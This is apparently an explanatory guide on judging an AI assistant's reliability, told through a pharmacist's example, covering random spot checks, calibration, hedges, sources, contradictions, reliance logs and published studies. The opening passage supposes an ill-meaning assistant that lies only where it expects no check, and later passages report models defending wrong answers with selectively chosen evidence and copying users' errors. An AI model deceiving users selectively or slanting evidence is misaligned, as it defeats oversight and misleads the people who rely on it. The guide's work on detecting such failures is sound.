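A clean record is no evidence of good intentions if an ill-meaning adviser would know which claims it could safely lie about. The pharmacist can make such lies riskier by waiting until she has the answers, then choosing claims to check at random and paying a solicitor to judge those she can't. Suppose an ill-meaning adviser would lie in ten of its claims about tenancies, and each claim has a one in five chance of going to the solicitor. The chance that none of the ten lies is checked is 0.8 to the power of ten, or about 11 per cent. Leaving honest mistakes aside, a clean result would raise her belief in the adviser's good intentions from 90 to 98.8 per cent.

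Surprise checks by a solicitor cost money and work only for claims that she can settle. Surprise also matters less if the problem comes from training, because the assistant isn't trying to predict her checks. In that case, the solicitor helps by catching mistakes that a hurried grader would have missed.

She could also start by following the assistant's advice on small decisions. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, show that when two parties' interests may differ greatly, both can benefit from starting with small stakes and raising them over time. A party with hidden aims then has a reason to behave well early on, because most of what it stands to gain lies ahead. In their model, the person receiving the advice has the hidden aims, so the lesson applies to assistants only by analogy. Starting small also protects her least on the last and largest decision,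 when the assistant has no future influence left to lose.

Many uncheckable claims have parts that a user can check. Suppose an assistant advises a tenant to refuse an offer, and the advice is sound only if four facts about the law and her tenancy are true and the adjudicator treats the marks on her carpet as ordinary wear. If she gives each fact an 80 per cent chance and the adjudicator's agreement a 70 per cent chance, and all five are independent, the chance that the advice is sound is 0.8⁴ × 0.7, or 29 per cent. Confirming the four facts raises it to 70 per cent, and the remaining uncertainty is about the adjudicator's judgement, which she cannot check.

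Developers use a similar method when they grade open-ended answers against a rubric, a list of features that a good answer should have. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) instead proposes letting users examine and challenge the steps that lead to an answer. With either method, the conclusion can still be false when the parts are true. Wen and colleagues found that their models sometimes defended wrong answers with real but selectively chosen passages from the text. So the pharmacist should also look for facts that the assistant left out, such as a clause in her lease about carpets.

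A user can make an assistant's forecasts checkable by writing each one down with a probability and a date. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the assistant gives each of a series of events an 80 per cent chance and 80 per cent of them happen, its average score is 0.16. If only 60 per cent happen, the average is 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every event a 50 per cent chance.

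Twenty forecasts are still a small sample. If the true rate is 60 per cent, the chance that 16 or more of the events will happen is about one in twenty, and that result would make the assistant look well calibrated or better. The earliest results will also come from short-term forecasts, which may be easier than long-term ones. By the time the rest arrive, the company may have replaced the model.

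If she can't wait, she can test the assistant on similar questions whose answers will arrive soon. Before relying on its advice about which medicines to stock for the next two years, she could ask it which of fifty medicines will run short next month. The answers can't be in its training text or on the web, so it has to predict them. But a shortage next month may depend on a delivery that is already late, while one in two years may depend on a factory that hasn't closed yet. So if the test raises her trust in its one-month predictions, it should raise her trust in its two-year predictions by less. For a dispute about the causes of a war, she may find no similar question that will be answered soon.

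## Judging a single claim by its stated confidence, sources and consistency

The pharmacist's estimate of about 79 per cent for tenancies applies equally to every claim the assistant makes about them. But some of those claims come with a hedge, some with a source and some with an explanation that contradicts itself. These signs can help her decide which claims to doubt if they appear more often with wrong claims than with right ones, or less often.

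Suppose the assistant is right on 90 per cent of claims in some domain, and hedges 40 per cent of its wrong claims and 10 per cent of its right ones. Of 1,000 claims, 900 are right, 90 of them hedged, and 100 are wrong, 40 of them hedged. So 90 of the 130 hedged claims are right (69 per cent), compared with 810 of the 870 unhedged claims (93 per cent).

A *likelihood ratio* gives the same result for any starting estimate. It is the rate of the sign among right claims divided by its rate among wrong ones, so it is 10/40, or 0.25, for a hedge and 90/60, or 1.5, for the absence of one. She multiplies it by the odds that the claim is right:

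odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

An accuracy of 90 per cent means the odds that a claim is correct are 9 to 1. A hedge lowers those odds to 2.25 to 1, or a probability of 69 per cent (2.25/3.25). The table applies the same two ratios to her own estimates.

| Domain | Before the sign | With a hedge | Without a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 90% | 69% | 93% |
| Medicines | 94.4% | 81% | 96% |
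| Tenancy | 78.8% | 48% | 85% |

A hedged claim about medicines is still almost as likely to be right as an unhedged one about her tenancy. If she judged them by tone alone, she would doubt the medicines claim much more than the tenancy one.

### Learning the two rates

The last row of the table is right only if the assistant hedges its claims about tenancies at the same rates as those in the example, and it may not. Suppose it adds "you may want to consult a solicitor" to most legal answers, and so hedges 70 per cent of its wrong claims about tenancies and 60 per cent of its right ones. A hedged claim would then be 76 per cent likely to be right and an unhedged one 83 per cent. If she used the rates from the example, she would think the hedged claim only 48 per cent likely to be right and might ignore good advice.

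All twenty of the claims about medicines she checked were right, so her checks show how often the assistant hedges when it is right but not how often it hedges when it is wrong. If it is right on 94.4 per cent of claims about medicines, she would need about 180 checks to find ten errors. Even then, if the assistant had hedged four of the ten, its true rate of hedging wrong claims could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent. With that range, a hedged claim in a domain with 90 per cent accuracy could be anywhere from 55 to 88 per cent likely to be right.

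A quicker method is to sort the claims into hedged and unhedged piles and check a random sample of each, as she did with common and rare facts. If 14 of 20 hedged claims prove right, she can estimate that a hedged claim in that domain has about a 70 per cent chance of being right, without calculating a ratio. She needs the ratio only to judge claims by their hedging where the assistant's accuracy is different.

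Published rates can give her a starting point. The hedging rates that Sadi and colleagues found give a ratio of 0.45. If 90 per cent of the assistant's claims are correct, a hedged claim would have an 80 per cent chance of being correct and an unhedged one 91 per cent, so those hedges were a much weaker sign of error than the ones in the example.

### Confident wording

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) measured how reliable confident wording is in five languages. Three models answered 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each language, after being given sample answers that prompted them to express certainty or doubt. Online workers who reported an advanced command of the language rated the wording of GPT-4o's answers as weak, moderate or strong, and software trained on those ratings rated the answers of the other two models,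 both versions of Llama.

When GPT-4o used strong wording in English, it was wrong 11 per cent of the time, compared with about 19 per cent for all its English answers. These figures imply a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.8. In Mandarin, it was wrong 18 per cent of the time with strong wording and 24 per cent overall, a ratio of about 1.5. For the Llama models, the strength of the wording made no measurable difference to accuracy, so a user who switched to one of them from GPT-4o could no longer use confident wording to judge which answers were more likely to be right.

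The researchers then tested how people respond to the wording, with 45 bilingual participants for each of three languages. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the start of an answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on strongly worded answers 66 per cent of the time in English and 79 per cent in Japanese. They also relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English, which the researchers consider a danger.

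Trusting GPT-4o's hedged answers in Japanese may be partly sensible. It hedged 59 per cent of its Japanese answers but got only about 23 per cent of the questions wrong. Even if it had hedged every wrong answer, at least 61 per cent of its hedged answers would have been right. In English it hedged at most 4 per cent of its answers, so a hedge there could have been a much stronger sign of error.

All three models came out in 2024, and the researchers had to prompt them to express confidence. Models seldom do this unprompted, and people rely on a plain answer even more than on one that claims to be certain. So the pharmacist will often have no hedge to judge by, and she shouldn't take a plain statement as a sign of confidence.

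### Asking for a number

She can ask the assistant how sure it is, but its answer is only one more piece of evidence. Suppose it reports at least 95 per cent confidence in 80 per cent of its right claims and 60 per cent of its wrong ones (invented figures). Such confidence is then 1.33 times as common among right claims as among wrong ones, so in a domain with 90 per cent accuracy, a claim made with it is 92 per cent likely to be right. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cautions that stated confidence may be a learned way of talking rather than a reflection of the model's uncertainty. It adds that people may trust a precise number too much even when such numbers are accurate on average.

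The training that turns a language model into an assistant seems to make its confidence less accurate. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open-weight models before and after this training on questions from 57 subjects. It measured confidence as the probability a model gave each possible answer. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 6 percentage points before the training and 22 points after it, although the models answered more questions correctly after the training.

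They also found that a model is more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as the model's own. They showed each model a question with one of its four possible answers, either as the model's earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. On average, the models were 18 points more confident in answers presented as their own when they gave a percentage, and 27 points more when they chose from phrases between "very low" and "very high". A third method, which used the probability the model gave to the word "true", gave a gap of 16 points. For GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the study, the gaps ranged from 8 to 22 points.

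Only one of the four answers could be right, so a model's confidence in all four should have added up to 100 per cent. The average total was between 198 and 315 per cent when the answers appeared as the model's own, depending on the method, and between 135 and 243 per cent when they came from the user.

The paper recommends presenting a model's answer as the user's own before asking how confident the model is in it. The pharmacist could do this by pasting the claim into a new conversation as her own. This should give her a lower, more realistic number, but it won't necessarily help her tell right claims from wrong ones. Three-quarters of the answers in the main test were wrong, so any method that lowered confidence in every answer would have brought it closer to the models' actual accuracy. The researchers generally saw no clear difference between the models' confidence in right answers and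 in wrong ones.

### What people take from the wording

A model can have useful information about its own accuracy that its answers don't convey. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared users' confidence in models' answers with the models' internal confidence. Internal confidence is the probability a model gives to its answer, which users don't normally see. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers with the models' usual explanations and estimated the chance that each was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o mini, which are all now old.

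The models' internal confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 75 to 78 per cent of the time. Participants' estimates were higher for the right answer only 59 or 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. People who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly were not measurably better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, especially on the multiple-choice questions. In an announcement from UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers uses "discrimination gap" for the difference between how well models and people tell right answers from wrong ones, and "calibration gap" for the difference between what models know and what people think the models know.

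The choice of questions may explain part of participants' overestimate of the models' accuracy. The researchers included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50 to 63 per cent of the time. Anyone who expected ordinary questions would have been too optimistic. The selection can't explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, though the wide range of confidence levels may have made the models look better at this than they usually are.

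In the second experiment, 179 people read answers worded as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's internal confidence. The surer the wording, the more likely they thought the answer was to be right. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the internal confidence, participants' estimates separated right and wrong answers better. So people can use hedges when the hedges are informative. But on the multiple-choice questions, the answers participants chose themselves were no more accurate, because they seldom knew the right answer when they had reason to doubt the model's. The pharmacist is better off than they were because she can look up the answer.

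### When the confidence label is wrong

People follow a confidence label even when it is misleading. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference on AI, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right on ten puzzles. The label matched the advice on eight puzzles (high confidence when the advice was right, low when it was wrong), was reversed on seven, and was medium on five.

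Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the confidence label matched whether the advice was right, and by 2 points where the label was reversed. Participants who started with a wrong answer usually switched to correct advice labelled high-confidence, but usually kept their own answer when the correct advice was labelled low-confidence.

These figures show what people do when a label is right or wrong, but not that they can tell which it is. Eight labels fitted and seven didn't, so overall they were hardly better than chance. The researchers suggest that people may have sensed the difference, because they rated the advice slightly more useful when the label fitted (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). Participants could also have solved some of the puzzles themselves and noticed that the AI was confidently wrong. Everyone saw the same puzzles with the same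 labels in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may account for part of the 18-point gap.

### Explanations and length

The assistant can explain a wrong answer as readily as a right one, so an explanation is little evidence that the answer is right, but people still treat it as evidence. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people eight two-choice questions each and showed them answers from a fictional assistant named Theta. Half of Theta's answers were right. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

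| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 78% | −11 points |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | −5 points |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | +5 points |
| Both | 80% | 77% | +3 points |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. The researchers got these explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, and it supplied reasons for both the right and the wrong answer to every question. The negative differences arose because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of people answer correctly, so the wrong answers often sounded more plausible than the right ones.

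Across the three models in the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, participants also believed answers with long explanations more than those with short ones, and believed answers without explanations least. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. But participants were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones when given a long explanation than when given only a statement of confidence. Fluency doesn't help the pharmacist either, because a model can write a false birthday as fluently as a true one.

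### Sources

Sources were the only addition to Theta's answers that made people agree more with the right ones and less with the wrong ones. This probably depended on what the sources contained. They came from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and the researchers found them real, relevant and mostly accurate, even when Theta's answer was wrong. In those cases, anyone who opened the sources could often see that they contradicted the answer.

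Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source got the question right 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had sources but didn't open any. Those who opened a source may have been more careful in general, and they still got nearly two-thirds of these questions wrong.

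A source the reader hasn't opened is therefore only weak evidence that a claim is right. If the assistant cited a source for 90 per cent of its right claims and 80 per cent of its wrong ones (invented figures), a citation would raise the estimated chance that a claim is right from 90 per cent to only 91. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, by Sohn, Hong and Park, cites earlier work in which about a quarter of ChatGPT's citations failed to support its answer. Checking a claim starts with opening the source and comparing the two.

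A hedge may prompt people to open the source. In a pilot by Sohn and colleagues, participants opened it 70 per cent of the time when the answer began "I'm not sure", and 30 per cent when it didn't. After opening it, they accepted 58 per cent of answers with a relevant source and 16 per cent of those with an unrelated one. But the pilot had only six participants, and its figures are hard to reconcile. Together, they seem to imply that people who hadn't opened the source accepted nearly every answer with an unrelated source and only about six in ten with a relevant one, although they couldn't have known which sources were relevant.

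### Contradictions within an answer

A contradiction is a more useful sign because at least one of the conflicting statements must be false. Kim and colleagues found contradictions in three of the 12 ChatGPT explanations for wrong answers and none of the 12 for right ones. One explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, put the share at about half.

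Twenty-four explanations are too few to establish that a contradiction proves an answer wrong, even though the raw counts give a likelihood ratio of zero. Starting from a flat prior, the pharmacist would estimate the rate of contradictions at 1/14 for right answers and 4/14 for wrong ones, which gives a ratio of 0.25, the same as for the hedge in the first example. A contradiction would lower her estimate from 90 to 69 per cent. An explanation without one would raise it only to 92 per cent, because most of the wrong answers also had consistent explanations.

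People notice contradictions, but many accept the answer anyway. Participants agreed with 70 per cent of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83 per cent when it was consistent. The three contradictions arose by chance on three questions, so the questions themselves may explain part of the difference. The explanations were also shorter than 180 words, and a contradiction would be harder to spot in a long answer about tenancy law.

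### Getting the same answer again

She can also ask the same question several times in separate conversations and see whether the answers match. If the model is guessing, it may guess differently each time, as it did when it gave three dates for Kalai's birthday. Suppose it gives the same answer five times for 95 per cent of the claims it gets right and 50 per cent of those it gets wrong (invented figures). In a domain where 90 per cent of its claims are right, five matching answers would raise her estimate that the claim is right to 94 per cent, while any disagreement would lower it to 47.

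Asking again can't expose an error the model makes every time, such as a popular misconception it has learned. If it gave five matching answers for 90 per cent of its wrong claims, agreement would raise her estimate by only half a percentage point. The actual rates probably differ between domains, because some errors are guesses and others are things the model has learned wrongly.

People seem to find repetition reassuring. In a small preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people answered three questions each with ChatGPT's help, then tried them again using follow-up prompts, such as asking it to explain why it might be wrong. Their final answer stayed the same in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. Some said they became more confident because ChatGPT gave the same answer several times. Repeated answers within one conversation are even weaker evidence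 than those from separate conversations, because the model's input includes its earlier answers.

### Combining signs

If two signs are independent among right claims and among wrong ones, she can multiply their ratios. A hedge with a ratio of 0.25 and a missing source with a ratio of 0.5 give 0.125, which lowers an estimate of 90 per cent to 53 per cent. But an assistant may hedge because it found no source. If the two signs always occurred together, the missing source would add no information, and the estimate should fall only to 69 per cent. Unless she has enough checks to measure signs in combination, it is safer to use the strongest one and give the others little weight.

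### Whether a sign keeps its meaning in another domain

The same model can be badly overconfident on one kind of question and not on another. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked Qwen3 30B to state its confidence as a percentage, the figure was 35 points higher for answers presented as its own on the questions from 57 subjects, but less than one point higher on school maths problems. A user who had learned from the maths problems how far to trust this model's stated confidence would have been badly misled on the other questions.

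Attempts to correct a model's confidence give mixed results. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that a correction learned on a standard set of maths problems also helped on a harder set, but one learned on the harder set generally made confidence less accurate on the standard set. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that its training method still outperformed competing methods when the researchers moved models between maths and coding. One competing method had matched its calibration on code but fell behind after such a move.

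*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for signs of confidence in models' internal activity. The signs it found with one set of questions carried over to others that needed similar reasoning, but not consistently between factual recall, logic and mathematics. Questions about medicines and tenancies both require factual recall, so these signs might carry over better between them than between recall and logic, though the study didn't test either subject.

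The best evidence that signs carry over from one set of questions to another comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), which adjusted how confident models' wording sounded. An adjustment learned on any one of three question sets also improved the wording on the other two on average, as measured by what the paper calls Faithfulness Divergence. But all three sets were general, and *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* warns that calibration may carry over poorly to specialised domains.

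If the pharmacist has learned that a hedge has a ratio of 0.25 for medicines, she could assume a weaker one for tenancies until she has checked some claims there. A ratio of 1 would mean that a hedge has no bearing on whether a claim is correct, so 0.5 is a reasonable compromise. A hedged claim about her deposit would then have a 65 per cent chance of being correct, compared with 48 per cent if she kept the ratio at 0.25 and 79 per cent if she ignored the hedge.

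## Deciding when to rely and testing whether the decisions are good

The pharmacist can't look up everything the assistant tells her, so she needs a rule for choosing which claims to check before she acts. A check is worth making if it saves her more on average than it costs, which is the case when

(1 − *p*) × *L* × *d* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the claim is right, which she estimates from her record, the domain and any signs that come with the claim. *L* is her loss if she acts on the claim and it is wrong, *d* is the share of errors the check would catch, and *c* is what she gives up to check.

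In the table, a check takes a few minutes of her time, which she values at 2 euros, and catches every error, so *d* is 1.

| Claim | Chance it is right | Loss if it is wrong | Average loss without a check | Check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trivial fact about a medicine | 94% | €5 | €0.30 | No |
| A dose | 94% | €10,000 | €600 | Yes |
| A deadline in her tenancy dispute | 80% | €500 | €100 | Yes |

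The dose is more likely to be right than the deadline, but not checking it would lose her six times as much on average. To justify skipping the check, she would have to be more than 99.98 per cent sure that the dose is right. By the rule of three, that would take about 15,000 checks without an error. Even 10,000 euros is a low value to put on a serious injury.

Few checks catch everything. If she reads the housing statute herself, she might catch 60 per cent of errors about the deadline, which would save her 60 euros on average at a cost of 2. A solicitor who charges 50 euros might catch 95 per cent and save her 95 euros. Her own reading is the better choice because it gains her 58 euros after costs, compared with 45 for the solicitor. If she finds no error, the chance that the deadline is wrong falls from 20 to about 9 per cent. Hiring the solicitor at that point would save her only about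 43 euros, less than the fee. With 5,000 euros at stake, she should pay for the solicitor as well.

The rule leaves out what she learns from a check about later claims. Suppose she expects a hundred more small claims about tenancies, each of which would cost her 9 euros if it were wrong. At 80 per cent accuracy, the average loss is 1.80 euros per claim. A check costs 2 euros, so by the rule she would check none of them. But suppose she checks one, and her prior estimate carries as much weight as about twenty observations. There is a 20 per cent chance that the claim is wrong, in which case her estimate of accuracy falls to 76.2 per cent and the average loss rises to 2.14 euros. Checking the remaining claims would then save her about 14 euros. A 20 per cent chance of that saving is worth nearly 3 euros, which, added to the 1.80 euros from the first claim itself, makes the first check worth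 about 4.70 euros. Early checks in a new domain are worth the most, because her estimate can still change a lot and most of the claims are yet to come.

*L* is also larger for mistakes that she can't undo. That may be why the students in *Assistant or Actor?* wanted more say over an email than over which version of an assignment to hand in, although the assignment had higher stakes. Another reason may be that they could verify the choice of file.

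### When she can't check

If she has no time to check the deadline, she has to compare the assistant's accuracy with her own. If her own guess would be right 55 per cent of the time, she would lose 225 euros on average by following it and 100 by following the assistant. She should therefore follow the assistant, even though one in five of its claims about tenancies is wrong. For a common dose that she remembers correctly 99 times in 100, she should follow her memory.

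She can sometimes do better than relying on either the assistant or her memory alone. If the assistant gives the deadline for a reply as 21 days and she remembers 14, she can reply within 14. An early letter does her very little harm, while a late one could cost her 500 euros.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes two ways to judge such decisions. *Outcome-graded* reliance is appropriate if the user accepts advice that turns out to be right and rejects advice that turns out to be wrong. *Strategy-graded* reliance is appropriate if she follows the AI when she can expect it to do better than she would. If she follows the assistant's deadline for that reason and it is wrong, she has over-relied by the first standard but not by the second. The paper argues that the first standard is poor because it depends on luck.

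She can get the comparison wrong by misjudging either side. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025), a dissertation based on a series of experiments, concludes that people can over-rely on an AI because they misjudge its competence and under-rely on it because they misjudge their own.

Following an AI that is worse than the user can make the user's answers much less accurate. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with a model that usually answered the questions wrong. Participants who could consult it got 9 per cent right, compared with 27 per cent for those who had no AI. Offering money for good answers raised the AI group's score only to 16 per cent. The researchers chose a bad model so that nobody could explain the drop as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But a participant who expected the model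 to be as good as the assistants she normally uses might have been following a reasonable strategy with a false estimate of *p*.

### Keeping a log

The pharmacist can test her decisions by recording, for each question, her own answer before she sees the assistant's advice, the advice itself, her final answer, and the correct answer once she learns it. This invented log has eight yes-or-no questions.

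| Question | Own answer | Advice | Final answer | Truth | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Switched to right advice |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Switched to right advice |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No | Switched to right advice |
| 4 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Rejected right advice |
| 5 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Kept a right answer |
| 6 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Gave up a right answer |
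| 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Agreed from the start |
| 8 | No | No | No | Yes | Agreed from the start |

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates to summarise a log like this, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the cases behind them. *Relative AI reliance* is how often she switched to the assistant's advice when she was wrong and the advice was right, which was three of four cases, or 75 per cent. *Relative self-reliance* is how often she kept her answer when she was right and the advice was wrong, which was one of two cases, or 50 per cent. Neither rate counts questions 7 and 8, because she and the assistant agreed from the start and we can't tell from her final answer whether she relied on it.

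She needs both rates because someone who always switches scores 100 per cent on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who never switches scores the reverse. Neither can tell good advice from bad, an ability researchers call *discrimination*. A simple measure of it is how often she switches to right advice minus how often she switches to wrong advice. In the log, this is 75 − 50, or 25 percentage points. It would be zero for someone who always or never switches.

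Six disagreements are far too few for her to conclude anything. If she and the assistant agree on 80 per cent of questions, she will have to log 200 questions to get 40 disagreements. She also has to find out the truth for all of them, or for a random sample.

Researchers measure over-reliance differently. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* counts it only when the user gives up a right answer. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, also count switching from one wrong answer to another, reasoning that the user gained nothing. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, finds little research on whether they are valid across domains. The measures also suit questions that have a single answer. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that most studies of over-reliance have used multiple-choice decisions. A letter to a landlord, by contrast, may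 combine some of the assistant's sentences with some of the user's own.

Raw counts of mistakes can also mislead. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) sorted about 315 student conversations with ChatGPT by outcome. In 46 of them, students ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly, and in 13 they followed an incorrect one. The study concludes that the students did not over-rely on ChatGPT. But if most of ChatGPT's suggestions were correct, students had many more chances to ignore a correct suggestion than to follow an incorrect one. We could tell which mistake they were more prone to only by comparing the share of correct suggestions they ignored with the share of incorrect ones they followed.

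### Relying too much and relying in the wrong places

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates two causes of bad results. A person may follow the AI too often or too rarely, or may follow it about the right number of times but on the wrong questions.

They define a person's *reliance level* as how often she chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own. They then compare her results with three others. The *baseline* is the better of the AI's results alone and her results alone. The *benchmark* is the best result anyone could get by choosing between the two answers on each question, given the information available at the time. The third result falls between these two and is the best anyone could get at her reliance level.

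Suppose the pharmacist and her assistant disagree on 50 yes-or-no questions about tenancies and 50 about medicines, and the subject is the only clue to who is right. The assistant is right on 40 of the tenancy questions but only 20 of the medicine questions. It can be right on 94 per cent of all claims about medicines and still be wrong in most disagreements about them, if she is even more accurate.

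| How she decides | Times she follows the assistant | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the assistant (baseline) | 100 | 60 |
| Follows it on tenancies only (benchmark) | 50 | 70 |
| Follows it 70 times, as well as possible | 70 | 66 |
| Follows it 70 times, equally in both domains | 70 | 54 |
| Follows it 50 times, equally in both domains | 50 | 50 |

The fourth row shows what she actually does, which leaves her 16 answers short of the benchmark. Four of these are *reliance loss* (70 − 66), because she follows the assistant 70 times when 50 would be best. The other 12 are *discrimination loss* (66 − 54), because she spreads those 70 evenly. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the distance from baseline to benchmark, which is ten answers here, to get 0.4 and 1.2.

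A warning to trust the assistant less could make her results worse. If she cut back equally in both domains until she followed it 50 times, the right reliance level, she would get only 50 answers right. Her reliance loss would disappear, but her discrimination loss would grow from 12 answers to 20. If she still followed it 70 times but gave priority to tenancy questions, she would get 66 right.

The example also shows why Guo and colleagues object to the usual definitions. Many researchers would say she relies on the assistant too little, because she gets fewer answers right than it would alone, yet she follows it more often than she should. An ordinary user will struggle to calculate these losses, because the benchmark depends on how often the user and the assistant are each right in each kind of disagreement. A modest log is enough, though, to calculate the user's switching rates for each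 domain.

### Why a trust rating can't replace the log

How much people say they trust an AI is only loosely related to what they do, though asking them is much easier than logging their decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between participants' ratings of their own reliance and how often they followed the AI's advice was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. People who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less, so a low rating may come from a careful user as well as a dismissive one.

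Trust ratings look more predictive in *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), where participants rated their trust in a simulated AI from 0 to 10 after each of 30 problems. Their ratings correlated with switching to the AI's answer on the next problem at between 0.80 and 0.95. But these correlations use averages for each level of trust, which hide most of the differences between individual decisions.

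Even a trust rating that perfectly predicted how often someone follows advice wouldn't show whether she follows the right advice. Doctors in the same study accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 per cent otherwise. A change in the average rating could therefore mean fewer mistakes of one kind and more of the other.

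### Disclaimers, highlighting and answering first

Researchers have tried many ways to improve people's reliance on AI. Comparing how often people switch to the AI's advice when it is right and when it is wrong can help show whether an intervention works. If the gap between the two rates widens, people have become better at telling good advice from bad. If both rates fall by the same amount, people have only become more suspicious.

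Bo and colleagues gave 400 American crowdworkers two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that it was right on about half the logic questions. One group saw plain advice, another saw it with a reminder to verify it, a third saw it with the model's uncertain words highlighted, and a fourth saw reasoning that implied the answer without stating it. The table shows the results for the logic questions.

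| Form of the advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

All three interventions reduced switching to wrong advice, but highlighting and implied answers also seem to have reduced switching to right advice. Only the disclaimer measurably improved how well people distinguished right advice from wrong, as judged by the ratio of the two rates. The same disclaimer appeared on every answer, so people couldn't have used it to identify which advice to doubt, but it may have prompted them to read more carefully. However, the researchers made twelve of these comparisons across the two tasks, and one result this strong could easily occur by chance.

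In the jar task, no intervention measurably improved participants' ability to tell good advice from bad. When the answer was only implied, they moved more than halfway towards the advice 45 per cent of the time, whether it was good or bad. Many may have skipped the last step of the calculation because it was too much trouble. On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to rely on the advice than after a right one, so the pharmacist shouldn't take her growing confidence as a sign that she is choosing well.

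Bo and colleagues point out that making people answer before they see the advice itself slows them down. Their experiment can't show how much this helps, because every participant did it. But the group with plain advice had a gap of only ten points, so answering first is not enough. On the logic questions, participants across all groups were right 36 per cent of the time before the advice and 46 per cent after it, below the 50 per cent they would have scored by copying the AI every time. They would have scored 62 per cent if they had chosen the right answer whenever either they or the AI had it.

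The pharmacist should still write down her answer first, because she needs it for her log, but she should not show it to the assistant. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, found that users' errors spread into an AI's replies, which made both its feedback and the users' final work worse. Training users in AI literacy and prompting made the AI less likely to copy their wrong rankings directly, but did not stop their errors from spreading. The training improved the advice people received, which is different from making them better at judging it.

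### Explanations and pauses that depend on trust

Srinivasan and Thomason tested whether an AI could correct for a user's trust when that trust was low or high. Members of the public answered science questions and doctors made diagnoses, with 30 or 20 people in each group. The simulated AI was right 71 per cent of the time in most experiments and 64 per cent in an overconfident version. Participants saw the correct answer after each problem. When someone's trust fell below 5 out of 10, the AI added an explanation supporting its next answer. In a separate experiment, when trust rose above 8, it added reasons why its answer might be wrong.

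The researchers added the share of right advice that people rejected to the share of wrong advice that they accepted. They report that giving supporting explanations when trust was low reduced this total by 9 to 38 per cent, and that giving reasons for doubt when trust was high reduced it by 19 to 36 per cent. The often-quoted 38 per cent is the best result from one of these experiments and applies only when trust was low.

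The total of the rates at which people accept wrong advice and reject right advice is a good test of discrimination, because it equals 100 per cent minus the gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong advice. Someone who simply became more suspicious would accept less wrong advice but reject more right advice, so the total might not change. In a later trial with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, the total in moments of low or high trust was 83.5 per cent without the intervention and 68.2 per cent with it. The gap was therefore 16.5 points without the intervention and 31.8 points with it.

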